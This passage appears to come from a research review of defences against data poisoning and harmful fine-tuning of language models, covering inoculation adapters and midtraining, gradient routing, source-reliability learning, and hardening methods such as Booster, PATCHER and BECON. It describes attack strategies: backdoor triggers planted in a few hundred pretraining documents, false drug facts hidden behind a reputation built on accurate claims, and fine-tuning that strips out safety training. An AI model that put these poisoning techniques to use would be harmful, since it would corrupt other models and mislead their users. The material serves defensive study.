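| Adapter with both gates | About the same as steering | About the same as ordinary fine-tuning |

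Concept ablation and a simpler method, KL regularisation, both offered a worse trade-off on average. KL regularisation, which penalises the model for changing its answers to neutral questions, did worst overall. Riché and colleagues adapted concept ablation by using their inoculation adapter to find the directions, so the result may not be quite fair to the original method.

The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals are wide and results varied a lot between tests. However, the baselines had an advantage, because in several tests Riché and colleagues counted only the best of up to three versions of prompting, steering and KL regularisation, but trained just one plain adapter.

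The adapters' advantage was clearest for traits that an instruction cannot bring out. In one of three such tests, Riché and colleagues trained a Llama model on 50,000 French answers written in a cipher that shifts each letter by a different amount. Inoculation prompting failed because the model could not write this cipher on request, so an instruction to use it did not make the answers less surprising to the model. With an adapter that had already learned the cipher, the model learned to speak some French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no ordinary French words. The other two tests involved hate speech, which the model refused to produce, and a base model that followed instructions poorly. All the adapter versions did well in all three tests, and steering did well in two.

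Adapters also left fewer hidden triggers than inoculation prompting. In three tests, models trained with inoculation prompting showed the unwanted trait under prompts that negated the instruction, copied its structure or shared its keywords. The plain adapter created no such triggers, the version with one gate created a few weak ones, and the version with both gates created clearly visible ones. In two of the tests, an automated search for harmful prompts also found no new triggers for the plain adapter or the one-gate version, though it can't rule out triggers it didn't try. This result makes sense because the model learned the task alongside an adapter that users cannot reattach with a prompt.

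### Inoculation midtraining

Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used it to teach a model in advance that certain misbehaviour belongs to a special context. They trained a base model with 120 billion weights on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AIs that behaved badly in a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token, and normally elsewhere. They later fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that said the model was in this mode. In some versions, the advice was in German, Shakespearean English or another distinctive style.

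Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning prompts but no special midtraining. Its misalignment rate on broader tests was 17%, compared with 41%. The model still carried the styles over to other questions, so it learned selectively. But ordinary inoculation prompting suppressed risky advice more and did about as well on the broader tests.

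Using a new token was meant to prevent ordinary prompts from reviving the behaviour. It did not:

| Mode named in the test prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

None of these prompts contained the token. The word "quarantine" alone was enough to undo the benefit for risky advice.

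The method is also hard to tune. It had little effect with 10 million tokens of documents, and it worked better with 300 million than with 1.8 billion. It worked inconsistently in a model with 30 billion weights. In a model with 550 billion, it reduced broader misalignment but not risky advice. Documents about an AI that mentions baking in every answer also reduced misalignment somewhat, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from having any special context, whatever its content.

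O'Brien and colleagues got more encouraging results when they used reinforcement learning to reward only risky advice. Midtraining on a mixture of their documents covering all three kinds of bad behaviour kept misalignment low in every run, whereas inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. When they also rewarded the model for following detailed formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better.

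### Gradient routing and knowledge localisation

Gradient routing (Cloud et al., 2024) controls where in the network a model stores what it learns. The developer reserves some weights for the unwanted material. On an example labelled as bad, training masks the gradient so that only the reserved weights change, and the developer deletes those weights after training. Knowledge localisation applies the same idea to a body of knowledge, such as a dangerous area of biology.

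Labels are never perfect, and a small example shows why the bad examples they miss could do less harm under routing than under filtering. Suppose one ordinary weight, k, and one reserved weight, d, both start at zero. The strength of the trait is k + d, and bad examples push this sum towards 1. Each step adds half the remaining error to every weight that is free to change.

Three correctly labelled bad examples raise d to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875, while k stays at zero. A fourth bad example has no label and so changes both weights, but k rises to only 0.06 because the remaining error is just 0.125. Deleting d then removes nearly all of the trait. If a filter had removed the three labelled examples instead, k would have been trained on the fourth alone and risen to 0.5. The reserved weight d absorbs most of the trait because the labelled examples have already trained it to produce the behaviour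 in the unlabelled one. Tan and colleagues note that this kind of absorption may be related to what happens in inoculation prompting.

The order of the examples matters in this calculation. If the unlabelled example comes first, k rises to 0.5 at once, and deleting d leaves half of the trait in place. Labelling good examples as bad makes the model less skilled, because anything it learns only from those examples is deleted with the reserved weights. In a real network, the outcome also depends on how cleanly a trait separates from everything else the model has learned. Africa and Holmes found that their inoculation token, which is simpler to use, performed about as well as gradient routing.

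### What the developer has to know in advance

All of these methods need some information about the unwanted trait:

| Method | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction that makes the model expect the trait |
| Stratified inoculation | The same, plus a few examples known to be free of the trait |
| Preventative steering | Opposite instructions that bring out and suppress the trait |
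| Concept ablation | A judge who can recognise the unwanted concept |
| Inoculation adapters | Examples that show only the trait |
| Inoculation midtraining | Documents about similar misbehaviour |
| Gradient routing | Labels for at least some of the bad examples |

A hidden adversary doesn't give the developer any of this information, but vague information is sometimes enough. The instruction about an unusual token worked without naming the trigger or the harm. Midtraining on documents about rogue AIs and malicious users reduced risky advice, even though the documents did not focus on it. Concept ablation starts from the changes that the suspect data causes, so a developer might notice a trait that nobody had predicted.

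The instruction stops working if it is too vague. In the owl experiment, an instruction about birds was already too general. Tan and colleagues' trigger was a conspicuous string of symbols, and a model might not recognise an ordinary phrase or a writing style as "an unusual token". Gradient routing does not protect against a kind of poison that has no labelled examples, because the reserved weights never learn or absorb it.

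False facts may be the hardest case. Suppose an adversary plants the claim that two obscure drugs are unsafe together, and the developer guards against it by training with an instruction to give false medical information. If the model already believes the drugs are safe together, the instruction makes "unsafe" less surprising and could reduce what the model learns from the claim. If the model knows nothing about the drugs, the instruction gives it no reason to expect one answer over the other, so the false claim is as surprising as it would be without the instruction, and the model learns it in full.

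## Do models learn more from sources that have proved reliable?

Even when a model can't judge a claim about two obscure drugs by its content, it may have evidence about the source. A careful human reader would give little weight to a website's claim if the rest of the training data contradicted most of the site's other claims. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can pick up this habit, to a small extent, from ordinary training. The paper calls the effect implicit meta-learning because the model learns how much to learn from each source, although nobody designed the training to teach this.

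### The experiment with random tags

Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with a random alias, such as "xyz", and wrote short definitions that linked aliases to people. Each definition included one of two tags, which were random six-character strings that stood for two sources. The training had two stages:

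1. The model trained on definitions and, as separate examples, on questions and answers about the aliases. If a definition had the reliable tag, the answers fitted the person. For instance, the definition might link xyz to Cleopatra, and the answers would say that xyz was a queen. If it had the unreliable tag, the answers didn't fit. It might link abc to Socrates, while the answers said that abc had lived in the UK.
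2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers. The tag was now the only clue to whether a definition was worth using.

The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases and counted how often the answers fitted the person named in the definition. The answers fitted more often when the definition had the reliable tag. The researchers ran the experiment 20 times, with new tags and aliases each time, and describe the difference as small but significant. It was larger when they asked for the name directly ("What is the name of xyz?"), although accuracy on that test was lower overall.

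Because the tags were random strings, the difference must have come from the first stage of training. The second stage contained no questions, so it did not train the model to favour either tag. The same kind of training example therefore changed the model's later answers by different amounts, depending on how reliable its apparent source had been.

The training loss was almost identical for definitions with either tag, because a model can memorise "abc Socrates" as a string of words without using it to answer questions about abc. A developer who monitored the loss, as in methods based on learning speed, would therefore have seen no difference between the two sources.

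The model also did not fully discount definitions with the unreliable tag. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with misleading definitions than on aliases with no definition, so it had learned some of the false information even though the answers contradicted it.

One result doesn't fit the idea that the model learned to trust the reliable source. The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had not seen before. When asked directly for names, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and it did not happen when they merged the two stages into one.

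### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

The effect was noticeable in Pythia models with at least 1 billion weights and was stronger in the larger ones. Size matters partly because the task requires knowledge, such as that Socrates did not live in the UK. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B, in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image network, so it doesn't depend on pretraining or on text. Results for T5, a model with a different design, were much less clear.

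Larger batches weakened the effect, and it almost vanished when each batch held essentially the whole dataset. Accuracy also fell as batches grew, so batch size may not be the direct cause. The implications for pretraining are unclear, because its batches are large in absolute terms but tiny compared with the corpus.

When the definitions put the person's name before the alias, the model did poorly on direct questions and showed no preference for the reliable tag. This fits an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". In the number puzzles, when the model had more questions about each alias, it no longer needed the definitions, and even consistent ones made no difference. A model may therefore learn which sources are reliable only when it needs those sources to predict something else.

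### Two possible mechanisms

One explanation is gradient alignment. Suppose the loss gradient is (1, 0) for a definition and (0.6, 0.8) for a related question. A small gradient step on the definition that lowers its loss by 0.1 also lowers the question's loss by about 0.06. If the question's gradient were (0.1, 0.995), the same step would lower the question's loss by only about 0.01. The model would learn the definition equally well in both cases but use it much less to answer the question in the second.

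Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment after the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions. The average cosine similarity between each definition's gradient and the gradients of its questions was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. Earlier theory suggests that training with small batches moves a model towards weights for which different examples have similar gradients, which would explain why large batches weaken the effect. But the experiments don't establish that this causes the alignment.

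The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions with the two tags in different parts of its weights and learn, during the first stage, to answer mainly from the part that holds the reliable definitions. New definitions would then be stored in the same two parts. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which tag an alias's definition had carried, using the model's internal state as it processed a question. The classifier failed with the standard word order, even though the effect was present. So the model probably doesn't check the tag when it answers. It might still retrieve information only from the reliable part and get noise for every other alias.

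*Taken out of context* (2023) describes an earlier experiment that is closer to a real dispute, because two sources make conflicting claims about which task a fictional chatbot performs. For some chatbots, the training data also includes demonstrations that agree with the reliable source. The experiment tests whether the model follows that source for chatbots with no demonstrations. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites both experiments as evidence that models absorb more from reliable sources. It interprets the effect as inference to an explanation, in which the model relies on the source's other claims because the source's reliability would explain the demonstrations. This interpretation describes the behaviour well but doesn't explain how the weights produce it.

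### A test with realistic documents

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial datasets, and they say the effect has yet to be reproduced with the data that real language models learn from. Slocum and colleagues came closer to testing this when they implanted false beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B, but they found little sign of the effect. They rewrote their synthetic documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The choice of source made no difference to how strongly the model believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

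This is evidence against a strong effect of reputation, though the two experiments differ. Slocum and colleagues relied on what the model had already learned about the institutions and did not show it any new record of the institutions' accuracy. All 40,000 of their documents also supported the same claim. The more plausible false beliefs were already strong after 10,000 documents, so there may have been little room for credibility to matter. A test with about 2,000 documents, when belief was only starting to form, would be more sensitive.

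### Source labels in pretraining

Developers usually pretrain models on text without labeling its source. In several studies, researchers instead put a label, such as a web address, in front of each document. These studies mostly measure how efficiently the model learns, so they provide only indirect evidence about adversarial data.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how much of the information they stored. A model trained on each fact 100 times stored about one bit per weight. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, it stored a twentieth as much, but adding a special token to the start of the useful text raised this to half the junk-free amount. Nothing in the training identified the token as a marker of useful text. However, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, "useful" here depended on how often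 the training data covered a subject, not on whether it agreed with other data. Adversarial text could also meet this standard, because an adversary can repeat a false claim.

Real web addresses can help too. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to match it, so adding domain names reduced the data needed by 33%.

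It isn't clear that the model had learned which websites to trust. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the average was still 56.7%. The model could have learned how useful each string's documents were, as in the experiment with random tags. But labels that described each document's topic worked almost as well, at 56.6%, and topic is weak evidence of reliability. The labels may just help a model organise its training data.

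Later studies found narrower benefits. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained a model of similar size with full web addresses. It matched a standard model while using 40% less data, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Without examples, the final scores were almost the same (46.9% and 46.7%). Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' procedure, possibly because they used different data and tests.

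They also tried labelling each document with a quality score, which is closer to a measure of trustworthiness, and found no benefit. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) got a benefit from the same scores when they stopped rounding them to whole numbers, but not from combining them with web addresses. These are weak tests of trust, since the scores measured educational value and the dataset already excluded documents scoring below 3 out of 5.

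Labels can also make a model worse at some tasks. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages, with labels that showed which grammar rules had produced each sentence. They tested the models without labels. Given the first five symbols of a sentence, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, compared with 7% for a model trained with three labels per sentence. With 25 symbols, the figures were 82% and 88%. The model trained with labels was worse at working out the rules from a short text. If the same happens with sources, a model trained with labels could be worse at recognising a poor source when its label is missing.

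### Reading a poor source is different from learning from it

Many more studies test how models treat sources in the prompt. A model that ignores a document in its prompt may still learn from similar documents during training, and the reverse is also possible. Reading a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so an error there affects one answer, whereas an error during training can affect every later conversation.

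Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters, labelled with web addresses and written in the style of sources that ranged from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. They told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. In one task, only a poor source contained the answer, so the model should have said that it didn't know. In another, a good and a poor source contradicted each other. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary without using anything from the poor source. These are the error rates when the poor source was fan fiction and the good one, if any, was *Britannica*:

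| Model | Only the poor source has the answer | The two sources conflict | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The models could identify the better sources when asked, but they often failed to apply that judgement when using the sources. Gemini, for example, identified fan fiction as a non-factual source in its reasoning, then included a grant programme that only the fan fiction mentioned. Models that reason before they answer did much better when two sources conflicted. All of these models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

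Style seems to be an important cue. Gemini's error rate averaged 9% for conflicts between synthetic documents, but it was 24% when Ahdritz and Kleiman paired real Reuters articles with articles from unreliable websites that also looked like news. An adversary can imitate a news style.

Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that models are credulous partly because pretraining mixes unlabeled documents from every source, and that training with labels might help. Models can use a track record supplied in the prompt. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which models adjusted their trust in other participants based on past interactions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar effect when they put definitions directly before the questions. After training, the model used new definitions tagged as reliable and ignored those tagged as unreliable. This preference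 was much weaker when the model had to learn the definitions through training.

### Forged labels and borrowed reputations

If a model learns more from labelled sources, an adversary has a reason to obtain the label. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model trained to accept whatever appears inside a "facts" tag in its prompt. When someone argued against a false statement from the tag, the model held on to it in 0.6% of conversations before this training and in 47% to 55% afterwards. A tool that measures signs of falsehood in the model's internal state gave these statements scores of about 1.5 before training and almost zero after it. The developers trained this behaviour deliberately, and the statements were in the prompt rather than in training data, but anyone who could write inside the tag would have gained the same influence.

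In pretraining, a developer can prevent the simplest forgeries by taking the label from the record of where the text was collected and deleting any imitation labels from the text itself. That doesn't help when the label is genuine but the text is untrustworthy. Graf and colleagues showed that outsiders can add text to reputable pages through discussion interfaces. An adversary's comment would have the same web address as the article above it, so it would benefit from the article's reputation unless the developer labeled the two separately.

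An adversary could also avoid a bad reputation by registering a new website. The result with the unseen tag suggests that a model may not discount a source with no history. On one test, such a source did better than one with a perfect record. A model that discounted every new source would be safer but would learn less from honest new ones.

A more patient adversary could earn a good reputation before making false claims. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a similar experiment, though they were not studying attacks. They made the reliable tag correct for 95% of aliases and the unreliable tag wrong for 95%. The model then learned more from false definitions with the reliable tag than from true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training data included answers that contradicted the false definitions. An adversary could match the reliable tag's record with a website that had 950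 accurate claims copied from an encyclopedia and 50 false ones. If the false claims were about obscure drugs, no other text in the training data might contradict them.

A source's record may also be false, because a source seems reliable to the model when it agrees with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could make a source look consistent, and that someone could exploit this. If an adversary planted a false claim along with questions and answers that agreed with it, the claim's source would appear reliable and an honest source that contradicted it would not. A developer could prevent this by checking the sources against a trusted set, but only on subjects that the set covers.

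## Models hardened against harmful fine-tuning

A developer who releases a model's weights, or sells a fine-tuning service, doesn't choose the data that other people will train the model on. Someone has to apply SEAL or preventative steering each time the model is fine-tuned. Hardening instead builds the protection into the weights before release, by training the model so that it should later learn harmless tasks normally and resist learning harmful ones. Ordinary safety training gives little protection of this kind, since earlier work found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can undo it.

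### Four conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) proposes four conditions for a hardened model:

- Resistance: harmful fine-tuning should not push the model past a limit on harmfulness that the defender sets. Under strong resistance, this holds however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance, the attacker can succeed, but only after many steps, ideally more than they can afford.
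- Stability: the model should perform about as well on harmless tasks as it did before hardening.
- Generalisation: the protection should also work against harmful examples that the defender didn't use, and ideally against other kinds of harm.
- Trainability: the model should learn a new harmless task in about as many steps as an ordinary model.

The paper calls trainability optional, because a model that couldn't learn anything would still be safe from harmful fine-tuning. But users who wanted to fine-tune such a model for harmless purposes would have a reason to remove the protection.

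Selective learning requires trainability, meaning that a hardened model can still learn harmless tasks efficiently. Suppose an ordinary model needs 100 steps to learn either a harmful task or a harmless one. After one kind of hardening, it needs 1,000 steps for the harmful task and 110 for the harmless one. After another kind, it needs 1,000 steps for both. The two hardened models are equally resistant to the harmful task, but only the first learns selectively. A test of trainability also has to use a harmless task that the model does badly at first, because otherwise a good score might only reflect what it already knew.

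### Simulating the attack

Several hardening methods date from 2024. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training, so the model learns to stay safe when later fine-tuning shifts them. RepNoise makes the representations of harmful examples look like random noise, so later training has less information from which to learn harmful behavior.

Other methods simulate harmful fine-tuning in an inner loop and then adjust the starting weights so that it achieves little. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, did this with a single simulated step. The developer needs harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Each round of training works as follows:

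1. Measure the loss on a batch of refusals (the safety loss) and on a batch of compliant answers (the harmful loss).
2. Take a small trial step in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest, as an attacker's training would.
3. Measure the harmful loss again and calculate how far it fell.
4. Go back to the weights from before the trial step, and change them to reduce

safety loss + λ × (harmful loss before the trial step − harmful loss after it)

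where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the trial step lowers the harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.4 and λ is 5, the penalty is 3. If the loss falls only to 1.9, the penalty is 0.5. For a small step, the fall is roughly the size of the step times the length of the harmful gradient, so the penalty flattens the harmful loss around the weights that the developer will release.

Huang and colleagues hardened Llama 2 7B and then fine-tuned it to judge film reviews, using 1,000 examples, some of them harmful:

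| Harmful share of the data | Harmful answers, ordinary safety training | Harmful answers, Booster | Review accuracy, ordinary safety training | Review accuracy, Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 81.5% | 92.9% |
| 5% | 21.9% | 4.8% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 8.3% | 93.1% | 93.2% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 25.5% | 92.9% | 93.4% |

The model learned the harmless task fully but picked up much less of the harmful behaviour from the same data. When 10% of the data was harmful, models hardened with Vaccine and RepNoise gave harmful answers 28.3% and 32.1% of the time, much more often than with Booster. But Booster's protection weakened as the dataset grew. At the same 10% share, increasing the dataset from 500 to 2,500 examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 3.8% to 50.9%.

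The amount of data used for hardening matters too. Booster needed only about 50 harmful examples to work well, but it failed with 20. In *Pharmacist*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025) found that a model hardened with a lighter version of Vaccine gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time when the hardening used 1,000 safety examples, and 51.3% of the time when it used 5,000.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated longer attacks. Their method, TAR, runs many steps of harmful fine-tuning from the current weights, then adjusts those weights so that the attacked model stays safe. The results depended heavily on how they defined "safe". When they tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then quickly fell again. When they instead trained the attacked model to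 be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text, the simulated attacker made little progress at any point.

### PATCHER

TAR has to simulate a new attack for every adjustment of the starting weights, so long attacks are expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which reuses each simulated attack:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful examples for a few hundred steps.
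2. Subtract the original weights, θ, from the copy's. The difference, δ, is the attack vector.
3. Train the original model to refuse harmful requests both as it is and with the attack vector added. The loss is ½ × (safety loss at θ) + ½ × (safety loss at θ + δ).
4. After up to 1,000 updates, simulate a new attack and repeat.

Booster directly penalises progress in learning harmful answers. PATCHER only trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated attack, yet this also made harmful answers harder to learn. Training against simulated attacks of up to 50 steps protected the model poorly, but protection improved quickly as the attacks grew to 300 steps.

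In the main test, the attacker fine-tuned all the weights of a small Qwen model on a mixture of harmful answers and school maths. On average over three sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 21% with PATCHER and 51% with ordinary safety training. Booster and TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, at 55% and 88%.

These figures depend heavily on the language model that judged the answers. With four other judges, the average rate of successful attacks was 14% to 22% for ordinary safety training and 10% to 17% for PATCHER. PATCHER still had the lowest average with every judge, but with these four it reduced successful attacks by about a quarter instead of three-fifths.

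The protection also carried over only partly to other harmful data. With two such datasets, PATCHER's average rates were 35% and 48%, compared with 56% and 57% for ordinary safety training.

### Some harmless data weakens the protection

PATCHER worked less well when the harmless part of the mixture was ordinary instruction data instead of maths. The table gives results for Alpaca and for Code-Alpaca, a similar dataset about programming. The benign scores measure general knowledge, where guessing would get about 25%, and instruction following.

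| Harmless data | Hardening | Attack success | General knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | None (ordinary safety training) | 48.8% | 35.7% | 13.3% |
| Alpaca | Booster | 70.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% |
| Alpaca | PATCHER | 42.8% | 41.9% | 13.7% |
| Code-Alpaca | None (ordinary safety training) | 48.7% | 26.0% | 14.6% |
| Code-Alpaca | Booster | 63.6% | 13.7% | 16.1% |
| Code-Alpaca | PATCHER | 36.2% | 29.8% | 18.1% |

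PATCHER didn't reduce benign performance. It cut attack success by 59% when the harmless data was maths, but by only 26% with Code-Alpaca and 12% with Alpaca. With ordinary safety training, the attack success rate was about 50% for all three kinds of harmless data. So the instruction data interfered with the protection PATCHER had added, rather than making the attack stronger in general.

The PATCHER paper suggests that general instruction data resembles harmful fine-tuning data more than maths does. This is plausible, since both teach a model to answer requests directly, but the paper doesn't test it. He and colleagues had already found Alpaca examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers, though some of these examples were maths problems. Booster showed a similar pattern, cutting harmful answers from 33.7% to 8.3% when the harmless data was film reviews, but only from 40.7%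 to 36.7% when it was general instructions. These two results are harder to compare, because the fine-tuning on instructions made five times as many passes through the data.

### Longer training and other settings

PATCHER continued to outperform ordinary safety training as attackers fine-tuned for longer on a fixed dataset. It was much more sensitive to the learning rate. At the three other learning rates tested, its attack success rate was between 45% and 64%, compared with 57% to 80% for ordinary safety training. Changing only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, could raise PATCHER's attack success rate from 4% to 45%. PATCHER also performed poorly when all of the attacker's data was harmful.

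Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, tested a newer method, BECON, against attackers who used only harmful data. BECON builds on *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025), which aims to slow harmful training by distorting the curvature of the harmful loss. The condition number, κ, is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. In an idealised case, after t steps of training, the squared distance to the best weights is at most

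(1 − 1/κ)^t × the starting squared distance

After ten steps, this limit is 35% of the starting value if κ is 10, and 99% if κ is 1,000. But the formula gives only the slowest possible progress. Nguyen and colleagues point out that harmful training can still be fast if the gradients are large, so BECON also flattens the harmful loss, much as Booster does. In a test with 20% harmful data, changing the curvature alone reduced harmful answers from 23.9% to 20.1%. Flattening alone reduced them to 10.4%, and the two together reduced them to 3.7%.

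When the attacker used only harmful data, BECON worked well against short attacks but not long ones. These are the rates of harmful answers:

| Length of the attack | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 times as long | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 10 times as long | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 20 times as long | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

Raising the learning rate had a similar effect, with all three methods ending at about 55%.

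The BECON model still learned harmless tasks. After fine-tuning on each task separately, it scored 93.5% on film reviews (compared with 93.9% for a model without hardening), 88.5% on sorting news (84.1%) and 16.0% on maths (18.2%). Its scores on two general tests fell by about four percentage points.

### Are these models selective or just slow?

Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, argue more broadly that hardening controls the speed of learning. They tested ten earlier defences, including TAR and RepNoise, on models trained to forget hazardous biology. All ten failed under ordinary fine-tuning when the learning rate varied.

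Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, makes parts of the network extremely sensitive to changes in the weights, then adds layers to compensate so that the model behaves almost exactly as before. Attempts to train the model further usually break it, whether the training data is harmful or harmless, so SpecDef provides resistance and stability but not trainability. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of such defences if the attacker accepts a larger model. They conclude that secure protection will have to come from methods that don't work by slowing training.

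This is strong evidence against permanent resistance, but a temporary slowdown can still be selective. If harmful learning takes ten times as long as before and harmless learning takes no longer, that selectivity could protect a fine-tuning service that limits training time. Booster and BECON both showed this kind of selectivity on mixed data. With BECON, fine-tuning on a dataset that was 25% harmful led to 7.1% harmful answers, compared with 27.9% after ordinary safety training, and maths accuracy was higher (15.6% against 10.5%).

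Other results suggest that hardening can also slow harmless learning. When the attacker trained only a small add-on to the model, models hardened with Booster scored 2% to 8% on maths, compared with 9% to 16% for models given ordinary safety training. Models hardened with PATCHER did better than both, at 17% to 23%. All these scores were measured after fine-tuning, so they may partly reflect maths ability the models already had.

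A bigger problem is that the harmful and harmless tasks in these tests differ in more than harm. A model learning to answer dangerous requests has to replace refusals with long, direct answers, while one learning to judge reviews or sort news only has to produce a short label. A hardened model might therefore resist any training that replaces refusals with answers, whether or not the answers are harmful.

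An experiment could separate these explanations by first teaching a model to refuse two kinds of request, one dangerous and one harmless, such as questions about gardening. Researchers would harden one copy against dangerous answers only and leave another copy as it was. They would then fine-tune both copies to answer each kind of request, using examples matched for length, style and starting loss, and count the steps needed to reach the same rate of compliance. The measure would be

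(hardened steps / ordinary steps, dangerous requests) / (hardened steps / ordinary steps, gardening questions)

If hardening raised the count from 100 to 1,000 for dangerous requests and from 100 to 900 for gardening questions, the result would be 1.1, and the model would mostly just be slow to stop refusing in general. If the gardening count rose only to 120, the result would be 8.3, which would be good evidence that the model resists harmful data in particular. The researchers would need to repeat the test with both kinds of example mixed in one dataset, and at several learning rates, because an attacker could easily avoid selective resistance that appeared at only one learning rate.

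## How clean data changes the effect of poisoned data

In experiments, adding clean data sometimes dilutes the poison and sometimes makes almost no difference. Some poisoned examples even have little effect until researchers mix them with clean ones. Most of the methods described so far score training examples one at a time, by their content, loss, representation or gradient. This makes sense if each example has much the same effect whatever else is in the dataset, but in that case adding clean data should simply dilute the poison.

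### Number and share

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested whether adding clean data during pretraining weakens the effect of poisoned data. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

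Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success. But every dataset had equal numbers of poisoned examples and examples of refusing harmful requests without the trigger, so the researchers never tested the poison without those refusals.

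For behaviour that needs no trigger, the share of bad data seems to matter more. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied how many contained subtly wrong health advice or insecure code. They then measured misaligned answers to unrelated questions:

| Share of incorrect examples | Misaligned answers, health advice | Misaligned answers, code |
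|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.8% | 0% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 0% |
| 75% | 30.5% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 61.5% | 17.7% |

The dataset's size was fixed, so a larger share of incorrect examples also meant a larger number of them. Draganov and colleagues varied the share and number of poisoned examples separately and found that the share mattered more. When 40% of the examples were poisoned, the attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones as with 4,000 and 6,000.

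Incorrect examples can affect a model even when its score in the table is zero. Wang and colleagues also tracked an internal feature that responds to toxic characters in fiction and elsewhere. Its activity rose substantially when just 5% of the examples were incorrect, though the model's answers changed only at much higher percentages.

### Training on clean data afterwards

Wang and colleagues also showed that a misaligned model can recover quickly. They took the GPT-4o model trained entirely on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 17.7% to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%, but the model then wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels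 after 180 steps.

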